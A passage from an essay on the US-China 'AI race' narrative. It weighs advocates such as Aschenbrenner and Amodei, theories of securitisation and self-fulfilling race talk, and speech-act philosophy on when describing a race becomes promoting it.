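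Aschenbrenner proposes a non-proliferation system backed by American military power, as with nuclear weapons, which he calls the only path that anyone has shown to work. The history is less encouraging than he suggests. America was the only country with the bomb for four years, and the Soviet Union still built one. Five countries had tested nuclear weapons by the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. To do better with AI, America would have to threaten or attack a nuclear-armed rival while America still had the advantage. Advocates of an American win ought to say whether they support that too.

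Katzke and Futerman's third danger is that American democracy would not survive the victory, because whoever controlled superintelligence would have too much power. Aschenbrenner trusts the institutions that already restrain the government, such as generals who refuse illegal orders. But one chapter earlier he warned that a dictator's robot army would never refuse an order. An American president's robot army would presumably be just as obedient, so replacing human soldiers with robots would remove that safeguard.

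Amodei takes this danger more seriously, ranking democracies second on his list of dangers. A writer in Current Affairs is therefore unfair to mock the entente as a story about good democracies and bad autocracies. Amodei compares armed democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which can turn against it. He proposes arming them carefully and within limits. He doesn't explain how anyone would enforce those limits on a government that already had superintelligence, and it is hard to see who could.

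The physicist Max Tegmark went further in a reply to Amodei, *The Hopium Wars*, arguing that in an AGI race between America and China "the only winners will be machines". That is too confident, since nobody knows that humans would lose control of AGI. But his objection still holds if losing control is fairly likely, because a country that has lost control of its AGI cannot use it to protect democracy.

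### When an advocate is to blame

The objections weaken the case for speeding up more than they weaken the case for staying ahead. A country can guard its labs and restrict its chip exports without hurrying to build superintelligence, though its rivals may not see the difference. Still, thoughtful people disagree about all of this, so an advocate's guilt can't depend only on which side he took.

Urging the United States to win an AI race is wrong only if racing is wrong or the advocate was careless about whether it is. Suppose a passenger on a ship shouts that everyone should get into the lifeboats. If the ship is sinking, she has helped everyone. If it isn't, and people are hurt in the rush, the others will want to know whether she had good reason to think it was, but they won't blame her merely for giving advice. Likewise, if racing is wrong, an advocate who took real care to find out may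 have made an honest mistake. Lying for a good cause would be a separate fault.

The more harm a recommendation could do, the more care it requires, so someone recommending a contest that might lead to a world war should have looked hard at the alternatives. Aschenbrenner laid out his premises where critics could challenge them and was frank about the dangers of a close race. He was less careful about treaties, to which he gave a paragraph, a long footnote and a jibe about climate agreements. He also had money at stake. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, reports that he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays. That is a reason to check his argument closely, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

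Amodei has a larger stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race between companies when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed that they all slow down. But he also changed his advice when the evidence changed, as one hopes a careful advocate would. That doesn't excuse everything he said before. He had recommended scaling quickly based on a guess, and a government that has started to race may find it harder to change course than he did.

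Both men are promoters, and both considered the question more carefully than an official who says America must win because everyone else in the room is saying it. They were also more careful than a reporter who writes, without checking, that China is racing to build superintelligence, although the reporter has not promoted anything.

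## The case that describing a race helps create it

A reporter who writes, without checking, that China is racing to build superintelligence may be wrong. Critics of the race narrative suspect that she is also helping to make the claim true. If enough people in Washington believe her, America will spend more on AI and develop it more urgently, Chinese officials will notice, and in a few years China may really be racing. She would then have played a small part, along with many others, in causing the race.

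A *performative effect* is a change in the world that happens because someone makes a statement and others believe it. Sometimes the change makes the statement truer. The usual example is a rumour that a bank is about to fail, which may cause the failure by leading customers to withdraw their money. Arbel and Tokson (2026) apply the idea to AI in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*. When one country invests faster because it thinks it is in a race, the other sees the investment as a sign of hostility and speeds up too. This is a *security dilemma*, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, so both arm. Each round of spending then looks like proof of the race, as Liu and Widder also argue.

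Most people who make this charge have aimed it at advocates such as Aschenbrenner. It isn't obvious how far their arguments apply to people who only report or predict a race.

### An early warning

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, raised the problem in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). The paper is dated November 2017, a few months after China announced its goal of leading the world in AI. It separated the dangers of the race narrative from those of an actual race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh worried about corner-cutting on safety and a greater risk of conflict.

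A story about a race could do harm even if no race followed. A company that believes a rival is about to win may skip a safety test even if no such rival exists. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) draws on their paper to argue that a race makes safety precautions and cooperation less likely, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality".

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the race rhetoric reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers and countries were announcing ambitious plans. So even in 2017 the rhetoric was partly a response to events, which makes it harder to know how much it contributed to the race.

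They also asked what AI researchers should do about both dangers, and looked for other ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI, ones that might encourage cooperation. In asking this, they assumed that people who only talk about AI can choose how to describe it and bear some responsibility for their choice.

### Who tells the story

Ó hÉigeartaigh's view later hardened. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a chapter in a 2026 book, he concluded that the story of China racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) makes the same case at greater length. It argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the strong version of the story is almost unknown outside the West. It also argues that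 the race to AGI that does exist is mostly between American companies, and that many of the people who talk about China stand to gain from investment or looser rules.

Transformer gives examples. Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete with it. One of the officials later decided this was a sales pitch. The next year Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have made companies test powerful models before releasing them. According to the site, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

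None of this proves that the story is false, because people with a commercial interest in a claim can still be right. The evidence from China's own policies is a separate matter. Rendall and colleagues also allow that some of the promoters probably believe what they say, but they see a resemblance to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats. This is a problem for honest reporters too, because a journalist who can't see inside a Chinese laboratory may depend on American executives to say what is going on there. Once she puts their claim in her own words, her readers won't recognize the commercial interest behind it.

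The official who doubted Altman matters as much to the argument as Altman does, because a warning about China changes policy only if someone with power accepts it.

### How AI becomes a matter of survival

In a 1998 book, the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of when people accept such warnings. *Securitisation* means presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that an audience accepts measures it would normally refuse.

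1. A speaker with enough authority to be believed declares that there is a mortal threat.
2. The speaker names what is under threat. This is usually the state, though it can be a civilisation or the whole of humanity.
3. The speaker offers a way out, which requires breaking the normal rules of politics.
4. The audience whose consent the speaker needs accepts the claim or rejects it.
5. If the audience accepts, exceptional measures become possible, and people may even demand them.

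Gideon Futerman, a co-author of *The Manhattan Trap*, has a good example of why the size of a danger doesn't determine whether people treat it this way. Suppose air pollution from a coal plant just across a border kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country. Nobody would expect that country to bomb the plant. But if a missile from the same place killed five people, the country might seriously consider bombing the launch site.

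The commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI followed the sequence closely. It had official standing, treated China as the threat and proposed an exceptional programme, which still needed Congress's acceptance. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing, finds that securitisation largely drives comparisons between AI and the Cold War, because officials and pundits see AI as essential to national security.

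In the summer of 2024, Futerman used the theory to criticize "Situational Awareness". Aschenbrenner presents much of the essay as a forecast, including his claim that the government will take over AGI development. Futerman thinks the essay is performative, meaning that it makes the events it forecasts more likely. If AGI turned out to cost ten or a hundred times what Aschenbrenner expects, only a government could pay for it, and a government would pay only if it thought the nation's survival was at stake. So the government project may never happen unless somebody persuades Washington that it is necessary, as Aschenbrenner was trying to do.

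The part of the argument about cost is weaker now that American companies have put hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres without a Manhattan Project. The argument still applies to the government project, which depends on officials believing in it in a way that a commercial data centre does not.

Futerman also counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", three concerned an "existential race" with China, and only one clearly referred to the danger AGI poses to everyone. Word counts are crude evidence, and any essay about geopolitics would produce similar results. But they are consistent with Aschenbrenner's open statement that superintelligence is a matter of national security.

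More worryingly, a country can race against nobody. The Manhattan Project carried on after the German bomb project had failed, and in the Cold War American officials raced to close a "missile gap" that did not exist. Futerman doubts that a government in that state of mind would ever use its lead to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner hopes. Its officials would have to stop thinking of AI as a matter of national survival after being persuaded that it was.

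Futerman, however, is criticizing a promoter. The theory applies to speakers who have authority and propose a remedy, and a reporter who mentions "the AI race" in passing usually lacks the authority and proposes no remedy. Such a reporter can contribute only by preparing the audience. An official who has read about the AI race every week for years won't ask the next speaker to show that there is one, so the speaker can go straight to the remedy. This is plausible, but describers would at most be helping promoters, and their influence is much harder to trace than Aschenbrenner's.

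### Sears and the record of past dangers

Futerman takes his evidence that national framing is dangerous from the political scientist Nathan Sears. In his 2023 dissertation at the University of Toronto, Sears studied why states so often fail to act against dangers to all of humanity. He examined attempts at *macrosecuritisation*, which is securitisation on behalf of something larger than a state, in these cases humanity as a whole.

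Sears examined ten cases, three in detail and the rest more briefly. Four concerned nuclear weapons: the international control of atomic energy, proliferation, nuclear winter and the campaign to ban the weapons. The others were biological weapons, the ozone hole, global warming, the climate emergency, biodiversity loss and AI. In each case, he looked at how people tried to present the danger as a threat to everyone, whether the great powers agreed, and whether they then did enough about it.

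In Futerman's account, the important failures were all cases in which a story about protecting the nation won out over one about protecting humanity. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union would not give up building a bomb until America gave up the bombs it had, and both governments came to fear losing an arms race more than they feared the weapon. Efforts on the ozone hole, nuclear winter, biological weapons and non-proliferation all count as at least partial successes.

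Sears, however, named "great power consensus or rivalry" as the central dynamic in his dissertation's abstract, which appears in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. That allows for another explanation besides Futerman's. Rivals tend to describe a danger in national terms and also tend not to cooperate on it, so the talk might result from the rivalry without causing the failure to cooperate. Stalin had reasons to refuse the Baruch Plan regardless of what anyone called it. Ten cases, several of them overlapping, are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

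Futerman once claimed a stronger link than the cases support. He wrote that national framing is "definitionally" dangerous if it leads to macrosecuritisation failure, because Sears had defined such failure to include not dealing with the threat. A reader objected that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition. Futerman admitted that he had put it badly and that states might sometimes act effectively even where macrosecuritisation had failed.

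The same history has other explanations. Matthew Rendall, who announced a journal article building on Sears's work in *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, points out that when the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity at all. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) studied nuclear weapons and climate change and found policymakers inclined to "eternalize" such threats, which suggests treating them as permanent conditions rather than emergencies. Disagreement about the threat and a tendency to eternalize it could both occur with AI even if nobody had ever called it a race.

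### Governments that copy each other

Richard Hanania, a political writer, also thinks "Situational Awareness" could bring about the race it predicts, but through imitation rather than fear. He thinks Aschenbrenner overestimates how rational governments are. Political scientists distinguish a "logic of consequences", in which officials work out which policy will serve their goals, from a "logic of appropriateness", in which they look at what people like them are doing. Hanania believes officials mostly follow the second, and that ideas usually travel from the West to China.

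Hanania's main example is biotechnology. Some American enthusiasts for genetic enhancement used to warn that China, free of Western scruples, would soon breed a generation of geniuses, but it did not. When the scientist He Jiankui created the first gene-edited babies, Western ethicists were outraged and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Hanania thinks Beijing would probably have taken more interest in genetic enhancement if Western governments had spent the previous twenty years discussing it as a matter of national security. He also traces the one-child policy to Western alarm about population growth.

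Aschenbrenner had seen part of the problem. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether the essay might wake China up, he called it a tough trade-off and hoped that more Americans than Chinese would read it. But Hanania thinks the idea would reach China even if Xi Jinping never read the essay, because once American policymakers read it and take it for granted that AI is a national security question, Chinese officials will start to think so too.

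The evidence for this is a handful of stories, and one of them fits Hanania's argument poorly. Americans can select embryos and hire surrogates more or less as they like, and China has not copied them. He explains that Chinese officials' first instinct is to ban anything that seems unnatural, and that no Western government had told them these practices were important. He may be right, but a theory that can explain both copying and not copying is difficult to test.

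Even so, Hanania's argument applies more easily than securitisation theory to people who only describe a race. A government that imitates its peers needs to know what they care about, and it can learn that from the news. Beijing could therefore pick up the idea of a race from an entirely accurate report that Washington sees AI as one, without anyone declaring a threat or calling for a remedy. Imitation could also spread restraint. Hanania was more hopeful than most about an agreement with China to slow down, if Americans decided they wanted one.

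### An argument among effective altruists

In November 2024, when the commission recommended its Manhattan Project for AGI, members of an online forum for effective altruists argued about whether they were partly to blame. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can, many of whom work on AI safety. One member, who had spent the day crying, wrote that the community had been careless and self-important and had contributed to an arms race. The member's reasons were that many important people had read Aschenbrenner's essay and that the groundwork for it existed before he became an author.

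Another member rejected the blame, asking whether "we" had made Aschenbrenner write the chapter on China the way he did. Someone replied that he would probably not have written it without the community's ideas and mentors. The sceptic accepted this, but said that nuclear weapons would not have existed without the physicists of the 1930s either, and that this hardly made the whole profession guilty. The sceptic was right to separate contribution from blame. Teaching someone or sharing his ideas contributes to what he later writes, but blame requires something more, such as having had good reason to expect that he would write it.

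A third participant thought they did have good reason, because the AI safety movement had always told people that superintelligence was near and immensely powerful. Its members could hardly be surprised that some of those people ignored the danger and decided to build superintelligence first. A member of the movement replied, "Should I lie to people?" He said many in the movement had kept quiet about AI's power, but he doubted this had helped, since the power becomes obvious anyway.

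This exchange is also a problem for Futerman. He wants leaders to see superintelligence as a threat to all humanity, which requires them to believe that it is coming and will be enormously powerful. Anyone who wants to race needs leaders to believe the same two things. A warning on behalf of humanity can therefore supply part of the argument for an American victory, however carefully the author words it.

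Members couldn't agree on what the community had done. One member checked the commission's witnesses and found two from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank with links to the movement. Neither had clearly argued for or against an arms race. Others remembered the centre's researchers correcting exaggerated claims about Chinese AI because they feared that such claims would start a race. Some of the same people had supported restrictions on selling chips to China, which another member called "a declaration of hostility". Those people are responsible for supporting a policy, which is different from describing a race. One member asked how often Congress adopts the commission's top recommendation, which would help in judging whether the community shares any blame.

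### Do the critics promote the race too?

The principle that every mention of an AI race promotes it is not much use, because under it, people who denounce the "AI arms race" are to blame along with Aschenbrenner. Liu and Widder put that phrase in their title, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh put "An AI Race" in theirs. Hanania would be to blame too, because although he recommended tightening security at the laboratories without making too big a deal of it, he did so in a public essay about AI and national security.

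Critics can answer that denying a claim is different from making it. A doctor who tells patients that a vaccine rumour is false repeats the rumour, but if they believe her, fewer people will act on it. Describing a race helps create it only if people believe the description, so a critic who persuades readers that there is no race makes one less likely.

This is a good answer as long as the denial reaches the reader. In June 2026, researchers at Cambridge published a collection of essays challenging the idea of AI as a contest that only one side can win (Bennett School, 2026). The contributors warned that portraying AI as an arms race could become self-fulfilling. Computer Weekly's headline, *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, turned this into a complaint about an arms race, as if everyone agreed that there was one. Readers who saw only the headline would have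 learned the opposite of what the essays argued.

Another reply is to offer a better description. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted one that would encourage collaboration. Arbel and Tokson suggest "American AI leadership", meaning AI that is safer and more reliable as well as more capable. Their description might well improve American policy. But they also think an American lead is worth having, and worried officials in Beijing may see little difference between that and trying to win a race.

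Critics could also admit that repeating the phrase does a little harm but argue that their correction outweighs it, particularly since their readers have already heard of the race. The reporter's readers have heard of it too, so her use of the phrase does just as little harm, but she doesn't include a correction. She could add one in half a sentence by saying that the race she means is between companies, or that it is unclear whether China is trying to reach superintelligence first.

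Critics would therefore do better to drop the claim that every mention of a race helps create it. Some already write as if they have. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who don't believe that a race to AGI is under way, note in *Against racing to AGI* that Kokotajlo's scenario "predicted, not endorsed" one. The charge would then apply to anyone who states as fact that a race exists, whether reporter or critic. *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, for example, urges people to abandon the thinking behind the race, but also asserts that in practice "an AI race has long since established itself". A reporter who writes that Bessent believes in the race and that others doubt it makes no claim about China. It is less clear whether the charge applies to a reporter who quotes Bessent and adds nothing.

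## Can a statement about a race be only a description?

A reporter who quotes Bessent's warning without comment can say that she only passed on his words. Her critics can reply that thousands of people who had never heard the warning have now read it. Both are right, because she is describing what she did in writing the sentence and they are describing its effects. Philosophers of language have several ways of distinguishing such an act from its effects, which make it possible to say fairly exactly when someone is only describing a race.

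### Saying, doing and bringing about

The philosopher J. L. Austin, in *How To Do Things with Words*, distinguished three acts. A *locutionary* act is saying words with a certain meaning. An *illocutionary* act is what a speaker does in saying them, such as stating, warning or ordering. A *perlocutionary* act is what the speaker brings about by saying them, such as convincing or alarming someone. One of his examples is the sentence "It is going to charge." Suppose a walker says this to a friend in a field with a bull. The friend may understand every word and still not know whether she is warning him or making conversation. If he runs because of what she said, she has made him run, whether or not she wanted to.

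Austin offered a rough test for separating what a speaker does in saying something from the effects of saying it. A speaker can warn people by saying "I warn you", but she can't convince them by saying "I convince you". Similarly, a columnist can urge America to race by writing "I urge America to race", but he can't start a race by writing "I start a race". If race talk does make governments race, that is an effect of the kind Austin called perlocutionary, and we can't tell from the sentences alone whether it happens.

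Austin first separated statements, which are true or false, from utterances that do something, such as "I promise". He later abandoned the division because stating something is also an act. A statement commits the speaker to saying some things later and not others. It can also misfire. Someone who hasn't looked into the next room can't state that there are fifty people in it and can only guess, however confidently she speaks.

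A speaker can merely describe something, in the sense that she states it without also urging anyone to act. Austin imagined someone explaining that when he said it was raining, he was not betting, arguing or warning, but simply stating a fact. But a speaker can't make sure that her statement has no effects. Austin pointed out that a person may deter someone from doing something just by telling him, quite innocently, what would happen if he did it.

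Both sides could be right in much of the quarrel over *AI 2027*. The denial that it recommended a race was about an illocutionary act, while Gyges's complaint about Vance was about a perlocutionary effect. But a disclaimer doesn't always settle what a speaker was doing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* points out, "You'll be more punctual in the future" may be a prediction, a command or a threat. Nobody would believe a boss who said it to a late employee and then called it only a forecast. The disclaimer about *AI 2027* is more believable, because humanity dies in the ending where America races on.

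### The shopper and the detective

The encyclopedia also retells an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A woman sends her husband to the shop with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists end up identical. But if both lists say butter and the basket contains margarine, the husband should change what is in the basket, and the detective should change his list. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*, and Austin's student John Searle used it to classify speech acts. People who assert or predict something try to fit their words to the world, while people who give orders want the world to fit their words.

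Describing a race differs from calling for a side to win it in what should happen when the words don't match the facts. A reporter who wrote that China was trying to reach AGI first should print a correction if it never was. Someone who wrote that America must win has nothing to correct if America falls behind, and will probably ask for more data centres to help it catch up.

A speaker who can influence the result of a race may be both describing the race and promoting it. On the day the White House released its AI Action Plan, Trump said he was there "to declare that America is going to win it", Axios reported. He might have been estimating how the race would end or announcing what his government meant to do. In *Intention*, Anscombe distinguished such statements by the reasons people give for them. Trump would be making an estimate if he defended his statement by pointing to American chips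 and engineers, and expressing an intention if he explained why winning was worthwhile. Although a president can't win a race by declaring that his country will win, he can perhaps enter his country in one by declaring it.

### What speakers leave unsaid

People also convey much that they don't say. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the example of a driver who mentions that he is low on petrol, and a woman who tells him there is a station around the corner. She hasn't said that the station is open, but the driver assumes that she is trying to help, and her remark would be irrelevant if it were closed, so he concludes that she thinks it is open. Grice called this a conversational implicature. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* explains, a speaker can cancel an implicature by adding something like "but I don't know whether it is open". She can't cancel what follows logically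 from her words without contradicting herself.

A good test of whether a statement promotes a race is whether the speaker can add "but I don't mean that America should race" without contradicting himself. After "China published an AI plan in 2017", the addition is harmless, though slightly puzzling. After "whoever loses is finished", it is surprising but consistent, since the speaker may go on to say that both governments should therefore stop. After "America must win", it is a contradiction.

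Readers can also infer things that a writer never implied. If a smoker's friend asks whether he intends to quit, he may take the question as advice when she was only showing that she hoped he would. An official who already wants a bigger AI budget will find encouragement in almost any article about China, whether or not its author was encouraging him.

### Five wordings

The tests give quite different results for five sentences that might all appear in an article about the same rivalry.

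| Wording | What would make it false | What the speaker does | What the speaker wants from the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030." | The council set no such goal, or set it for another date | Reports | To believe that China has this plan |
| "They are racing." | One of them isn't trying to get there first | Asserts | To believe something about both countries' aims |
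| "A race is inevitable." | People could still prevent it | Predicts | To stop hoping to prevent it |
| "Whoever loses is finished." | The loser could recover | Warns | To fear losing |
| "America must win." | No fact could, unless the speaker says what winning is for | Urges | To help America win |

A dated report of the Chinese government's plan is the safest kind of statement, because anyone can check it against the plan. The plan sets out what China means to do, but a reporter can describe it without wanting China or anyone else to do anything. She may still imply something by where she puts the sentence. In an article about the Pentagon's budget, readers will take the Chinese plan as a reason for the spending.

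"They are racing" may be false. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI, added to the evidence against it in The Wire China, reporting that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent. But many people who say "they are racing" only mean that Chinese and American companies are competing, which is true. Austin's example of such a rough statement is "France is hexagonal", which is good enough for a general but not for a geographer. Similarly, "they are racing" is good enough for an investor comparing chatbots, but not for a commission deciding whether America needs an AGI programme.

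How firmly the writer states the claim also matters. Someone who asserts something should be able to say how they know it. Someone who offers a conjecture needs only some reason to believe it, and someone who guesses doesn't need even that. A reporter who can't say how she knows China's aims should write that China may be racing.

"A race is inevitable" is much harder to test than an ordinary forecast. If a race began next year, that wouldn't show that nobody could have prevented it, and if none had begun by 2040, the speaker could say that it was still coming. *AI 2027* is more useful as a forecast because it attaches months to its events, so readers can see where it went wrong. "Inevitable" also means something different when a president says it. An outside analyst is predicting what governments will do, whereas a president is partly announcing his own decision while making it sound as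 if he had no choice.

The warning "whoever loses is finished" is also a claim that may be true or false, just as anyone who warns that a bull is about to charge also asserts that it is. Past contests provide mixed evidence. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen points out that the Second World War would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the atomic bomb first. It is less clear that coming second, third or fourth mattered so much during the Cold War. Trump's version, "whoever wins AI wins", is nearly impossible to disprove because it has so little content. Chris Lehane of OpenAI was more specific when he told an Axios event that the winner "ends up building the AI rails for the world". That could turn out to be false, and it is much less frightening, because a country that lost would still exist, though it would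 have to use somebody else's rails.

### Two kinds of "must"

"America must win" can describe what a goal requires, and is only sometimes a call to action. "You must leave now to catch the six o'clock train" can be true even if you have no reason to catch the train, and a friend who hopes you will stay can agree with it. Similarly, an analyst might write that America must win the race for customers if it wants other countries to depend on its technology. Her claim would be false if America could achieve that goal another way, and she could believe the claim while thinking the goal was bad.

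The unconditional "must" leaves out the "if". A politician who tells a rally that America must win wants the crowd to support the effort, whether or not they want what winning would bring. Pointing out that China is ahead would not refute him.

Adding an "if" doesn't always turn urging into description. A robber who says that you must hand over your wallet if you want to live may be stating a true conditional, but he is also demanding the wallet, because he knows you want to live. "If America wants to survive, it must win" works in much the same way, because an American politician can hardly reply that he doesn't mind if America loses. OpenAI used a similar argument when it asked for policies it wanted and warned that otherwise "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI" (quoted by The Wire China).

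A conditional "must" counts as description only when the speaker really leaves the listener free to reject the goal. We can test this by asking how the speaker would react if the listener did reject it. The analyst would have no complaint, since she was only explaining what the goal required, but the robber would be disappointed.

### What comes with the word "race"

Roggeveen, like Anthropic, dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line and a winner. Axios points out that earlier races had goals anyone could understand, such as building a bomb before Hitler or putting a man on the moon. The word also makes it easy to picture only two runners and forget that Britain, South Korea and the European Union are developing AI too.

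The word "race" makes speed seem like the main virtue, but an AI company that spends six months checking its model may be doing the most useful thing it can. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that thinking of AI as a race makes speed the priority and makes it politically harder to share information about risks. Xiao adds that it hides how much the American and Chinese industries still depend on the same supply chains, researchers and open-source software.

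Unlike "race," "arms race" suggests a contest that may have no finish line and can leave both sides poorer and less safe. Writers who alternate between "AI race" and "AI arms race" for variety are therefore also changing their claim.

A defender might reply that "race" is a dead metaphor, like "price war". It probably is for most readers, but some people do reason from it. Trump's reply to the call for a slowdown, that America was ahead, makes sense only if staying ahead is what matters. A better phrase is also hard to find. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology whom Roggeveen quotes, prefers to say that countries need to "win the AI future", which no longer implies a finish line but still implies a winner. "Competition" and "rivalry" assume less.

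Race talk can also carry assumptions about Chinese people. McInerney (2024), in *Yellow Techno-Peril*, used daily news alerts to follow American coverage of the "AI arms race" in 2022 and 2023. She found commentators and officials presenting the rivalry as a clash between two civilisations. This leaves little room for an agreement, since a civilisation's nature supposedly can't change the way a government's policy can. In one of her examples, an American general said that the United States was a "Judeo-Christian society" with "a moral compass", and that not everybody had one. In another, a journalist traced China's advantage in AI to Confucius and to the "docility" of its citizens.

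McInerney connects such remarks to the "Yellow Peril", an old Western fear of domination by people from Asia. In the 1980s many Americans directed this fear at Japan, whose car industry was overtaking theirs. In 1982 two laid-off car workers in Detroit killed Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draughtsman, and blamed him for their unemployment. Such stories present people of Asian descent as extensions of a foreign state. McInerney sees the same thinking in the China Initiative, the Justice Department's campaign against economic espionage from 2018 to 2022. An investigation by *MIT Technology Review* found that 88 per cent of the defendants had Chinese heritage.

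McInerney chose her examples to show a pattern and didn't count how often it occurred, so her article can't show what share of race coverage is like this. Nor does it show that talk about AI caused the China Initiative, which began as a campaign against spying. But she does identify a problem with the word "they" in "they are racing", which could mean a government, a handful of companies or more than a billion people. A reporter can avoid this ambiguity by naming the State Council. Even then, a small difference in wording can change the claim. McInerney writes that China plans to become "the world leader" in AI, a position only one country can hold, while other accounts use "a world leader", which several countries could be at once.

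### How remarks change what others can say

McGowan (2022), in *Beyond Speech Acts*, gives a reason to doubt that people who only describe a race are safe from the charge of promoting it. Her subject is hate speech, but her argument is about conversation in general. A college president who bans smoking indoors has the authority to change what other people may do, and intends to change it. McGowan argues that ordinary remarks change what is acceptable all the time, even when the speaker has no such authority or intention. For example, once a woman mentions the stain on her own blouse, other people may comment on it too.

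McGowan explains this with the philosopher David Lewis's idea that a conversation has a kind of score, a running record of everything that affects what people can properly say next, including the topic and what they are taking for granted. Suppose she and her neighbour are talking about his dog, and she mentions hers. From then on, "the dog" means her dog, and anyone who uses the phrase for his will cause confusion. She didn't mean to make a rule and hardly noticed that she had. Every remark changes the score, and so changes what is appropriate afterwards.

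A passing mention of "the AI race" at a hearing on AI safety could lead others to take the race for granted, even if the person who mentioned it had no wish to promote it. The next speaker can ask who is ahead without first showing that there is a race, and someone who asks whether there is one then seems to be holding up the meeting.

With enough repetition, these small changes may last. McInerney quotes a 2018 count in which a Google search for "AI arms race" returned fewer than 300 results before 2016 and more than 50,000 two years later. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, reports that race rhetoric has gone from an occasional talking point to an institutionalised position. Companies and security officials now use it to oppose rules on competition and privacy. McGowan's theory would predict this kind of change, but successful lobbying would also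 explain it.

The theory is less damaging to describers than it seems. McGowan thinks that everyone who speaks unavoidably changes these small rules. A critic who announces that there is no AI race has also made the race the topic of conversation. So the theory can't separate describing from promoting. We also have to ask which rules a remark changes and whether the change is harmful, which McGowan says takes social science as well as philosophy. A newspaper article is also not much like a conversation, because an official who reads it can question its assumptions without feeling rude.

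### Three published examples

The AsiaOne report on Xi's visit to Washington says that "the race for AI supremacy" will probably hang over the meeting. The author doesn't urge anyone to do anything, and the prediction would be false if AI turned out not to matter at the meeting. But the author takes the race itself for granted, which philosophers call a presupposition. In McGowan's example, someone who says her sister has just bought a house takes it for granted that she has a sister. A reader who answers "No, it won't" denies only that the race will hang over the meeting. To deny that there is a race, he has to object to something the author never argued for. The report's headline uses a safer phrase, "AI rivalry".

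The AI Action Plan describes the United States as being "in a race to achieve global dominance". Unlike a reporter, the White House is taking part in the race it describes. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Anscombe's view that people don't learn what they are intentionally doing by observing themselves. A shopper, for example, doesn't need to look in his basket to know what he is trying to buy. In the same way, the White House doesn't need evidence to know whether it is trying to win, and by publishing the plan it helped to put America in the race. It still needs evidence about China's aims, as much as any reporter does.

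In "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner's phrase "if and when", about China's leaders recognising the importance of AGI, can be read as only a forecast. The "if" leaves open that they may never do so, though the "when" suggests that they will. His chapter title, "The Free World Must Prevail", is more than a forecast. The "must" is conditional, since the chapter explains what he thinks would follow from a defeat. But he would hardly be satisfied with a reader who accepted his reasoning and still said that the free world needn't prevail.

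### Where the line falls

A statement that a race exists can therefore be only a description, even if it is false. A false report may be careless or dishonest, but that doesn't make it a call to race. The dated report of China's plan is a description, and so is "they are racing", though a good reporter would say who is racing and for what. "A race is inevitable" is a description when an outside observer says it, but much less clearly so when a government that could decide not to race says it. "America must win" is a description only if it comes with a condition that the listener is free to reject.

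"Whoever loses is finished" is the hardest statement to classify, because someone arguing for a treaty could say it as easily as a general asking for a larger budget. Bessent's warning is like this, and it counts as promotion because he was speaking for a government that wanted to win, not because of its wording.

A reporter who quotes Bessent's warning about a Chinese victory has not issued the warning herself. If that victory would be harmless, Bessent is wrong, but her report is still accurate as long as he said it. If her next paragraph calls AI "a contest for survival" without quoting anyone, she is warning her readers too.

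## How far accuracy excuses the speaker

A reporter who quotes Bessent correctly is accurate about what he said, though not necessarily about China. If she writes in her own words that the United States and China are racing to build AGI, she will want to defend herself by saying it is true. Whether it is true depends on four things that people usually treat as one.

The claim that China is racing the United States to AGI is accurate only if four conditions hold. China must intend to get there first. Its government must be directing the effort, since a company may want AGI without its government caring much. The country must commit enough money and computing power to have a chance. And its leaders must know they are in a contest, because a woman running for a bus isn't racing the man who happens to be running beside her. The same conditions apply to the United States, though few people check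 them.

### Beijing's plans

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, a ten-year programme for spreading AI through almost every industry and part of society. Adoption of "smart terminals" is supposed to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and reach 90 per cent by 2030, according to CGTN's *China unveils roadmap for AI integration across the economy* (2025). The State Council also favours open-source AI, which anyone can download and build on. A government that expected the first country with AGI to dominate forever would have little reason to help its rivals like this, though a country that is behind may share its AI to win users.

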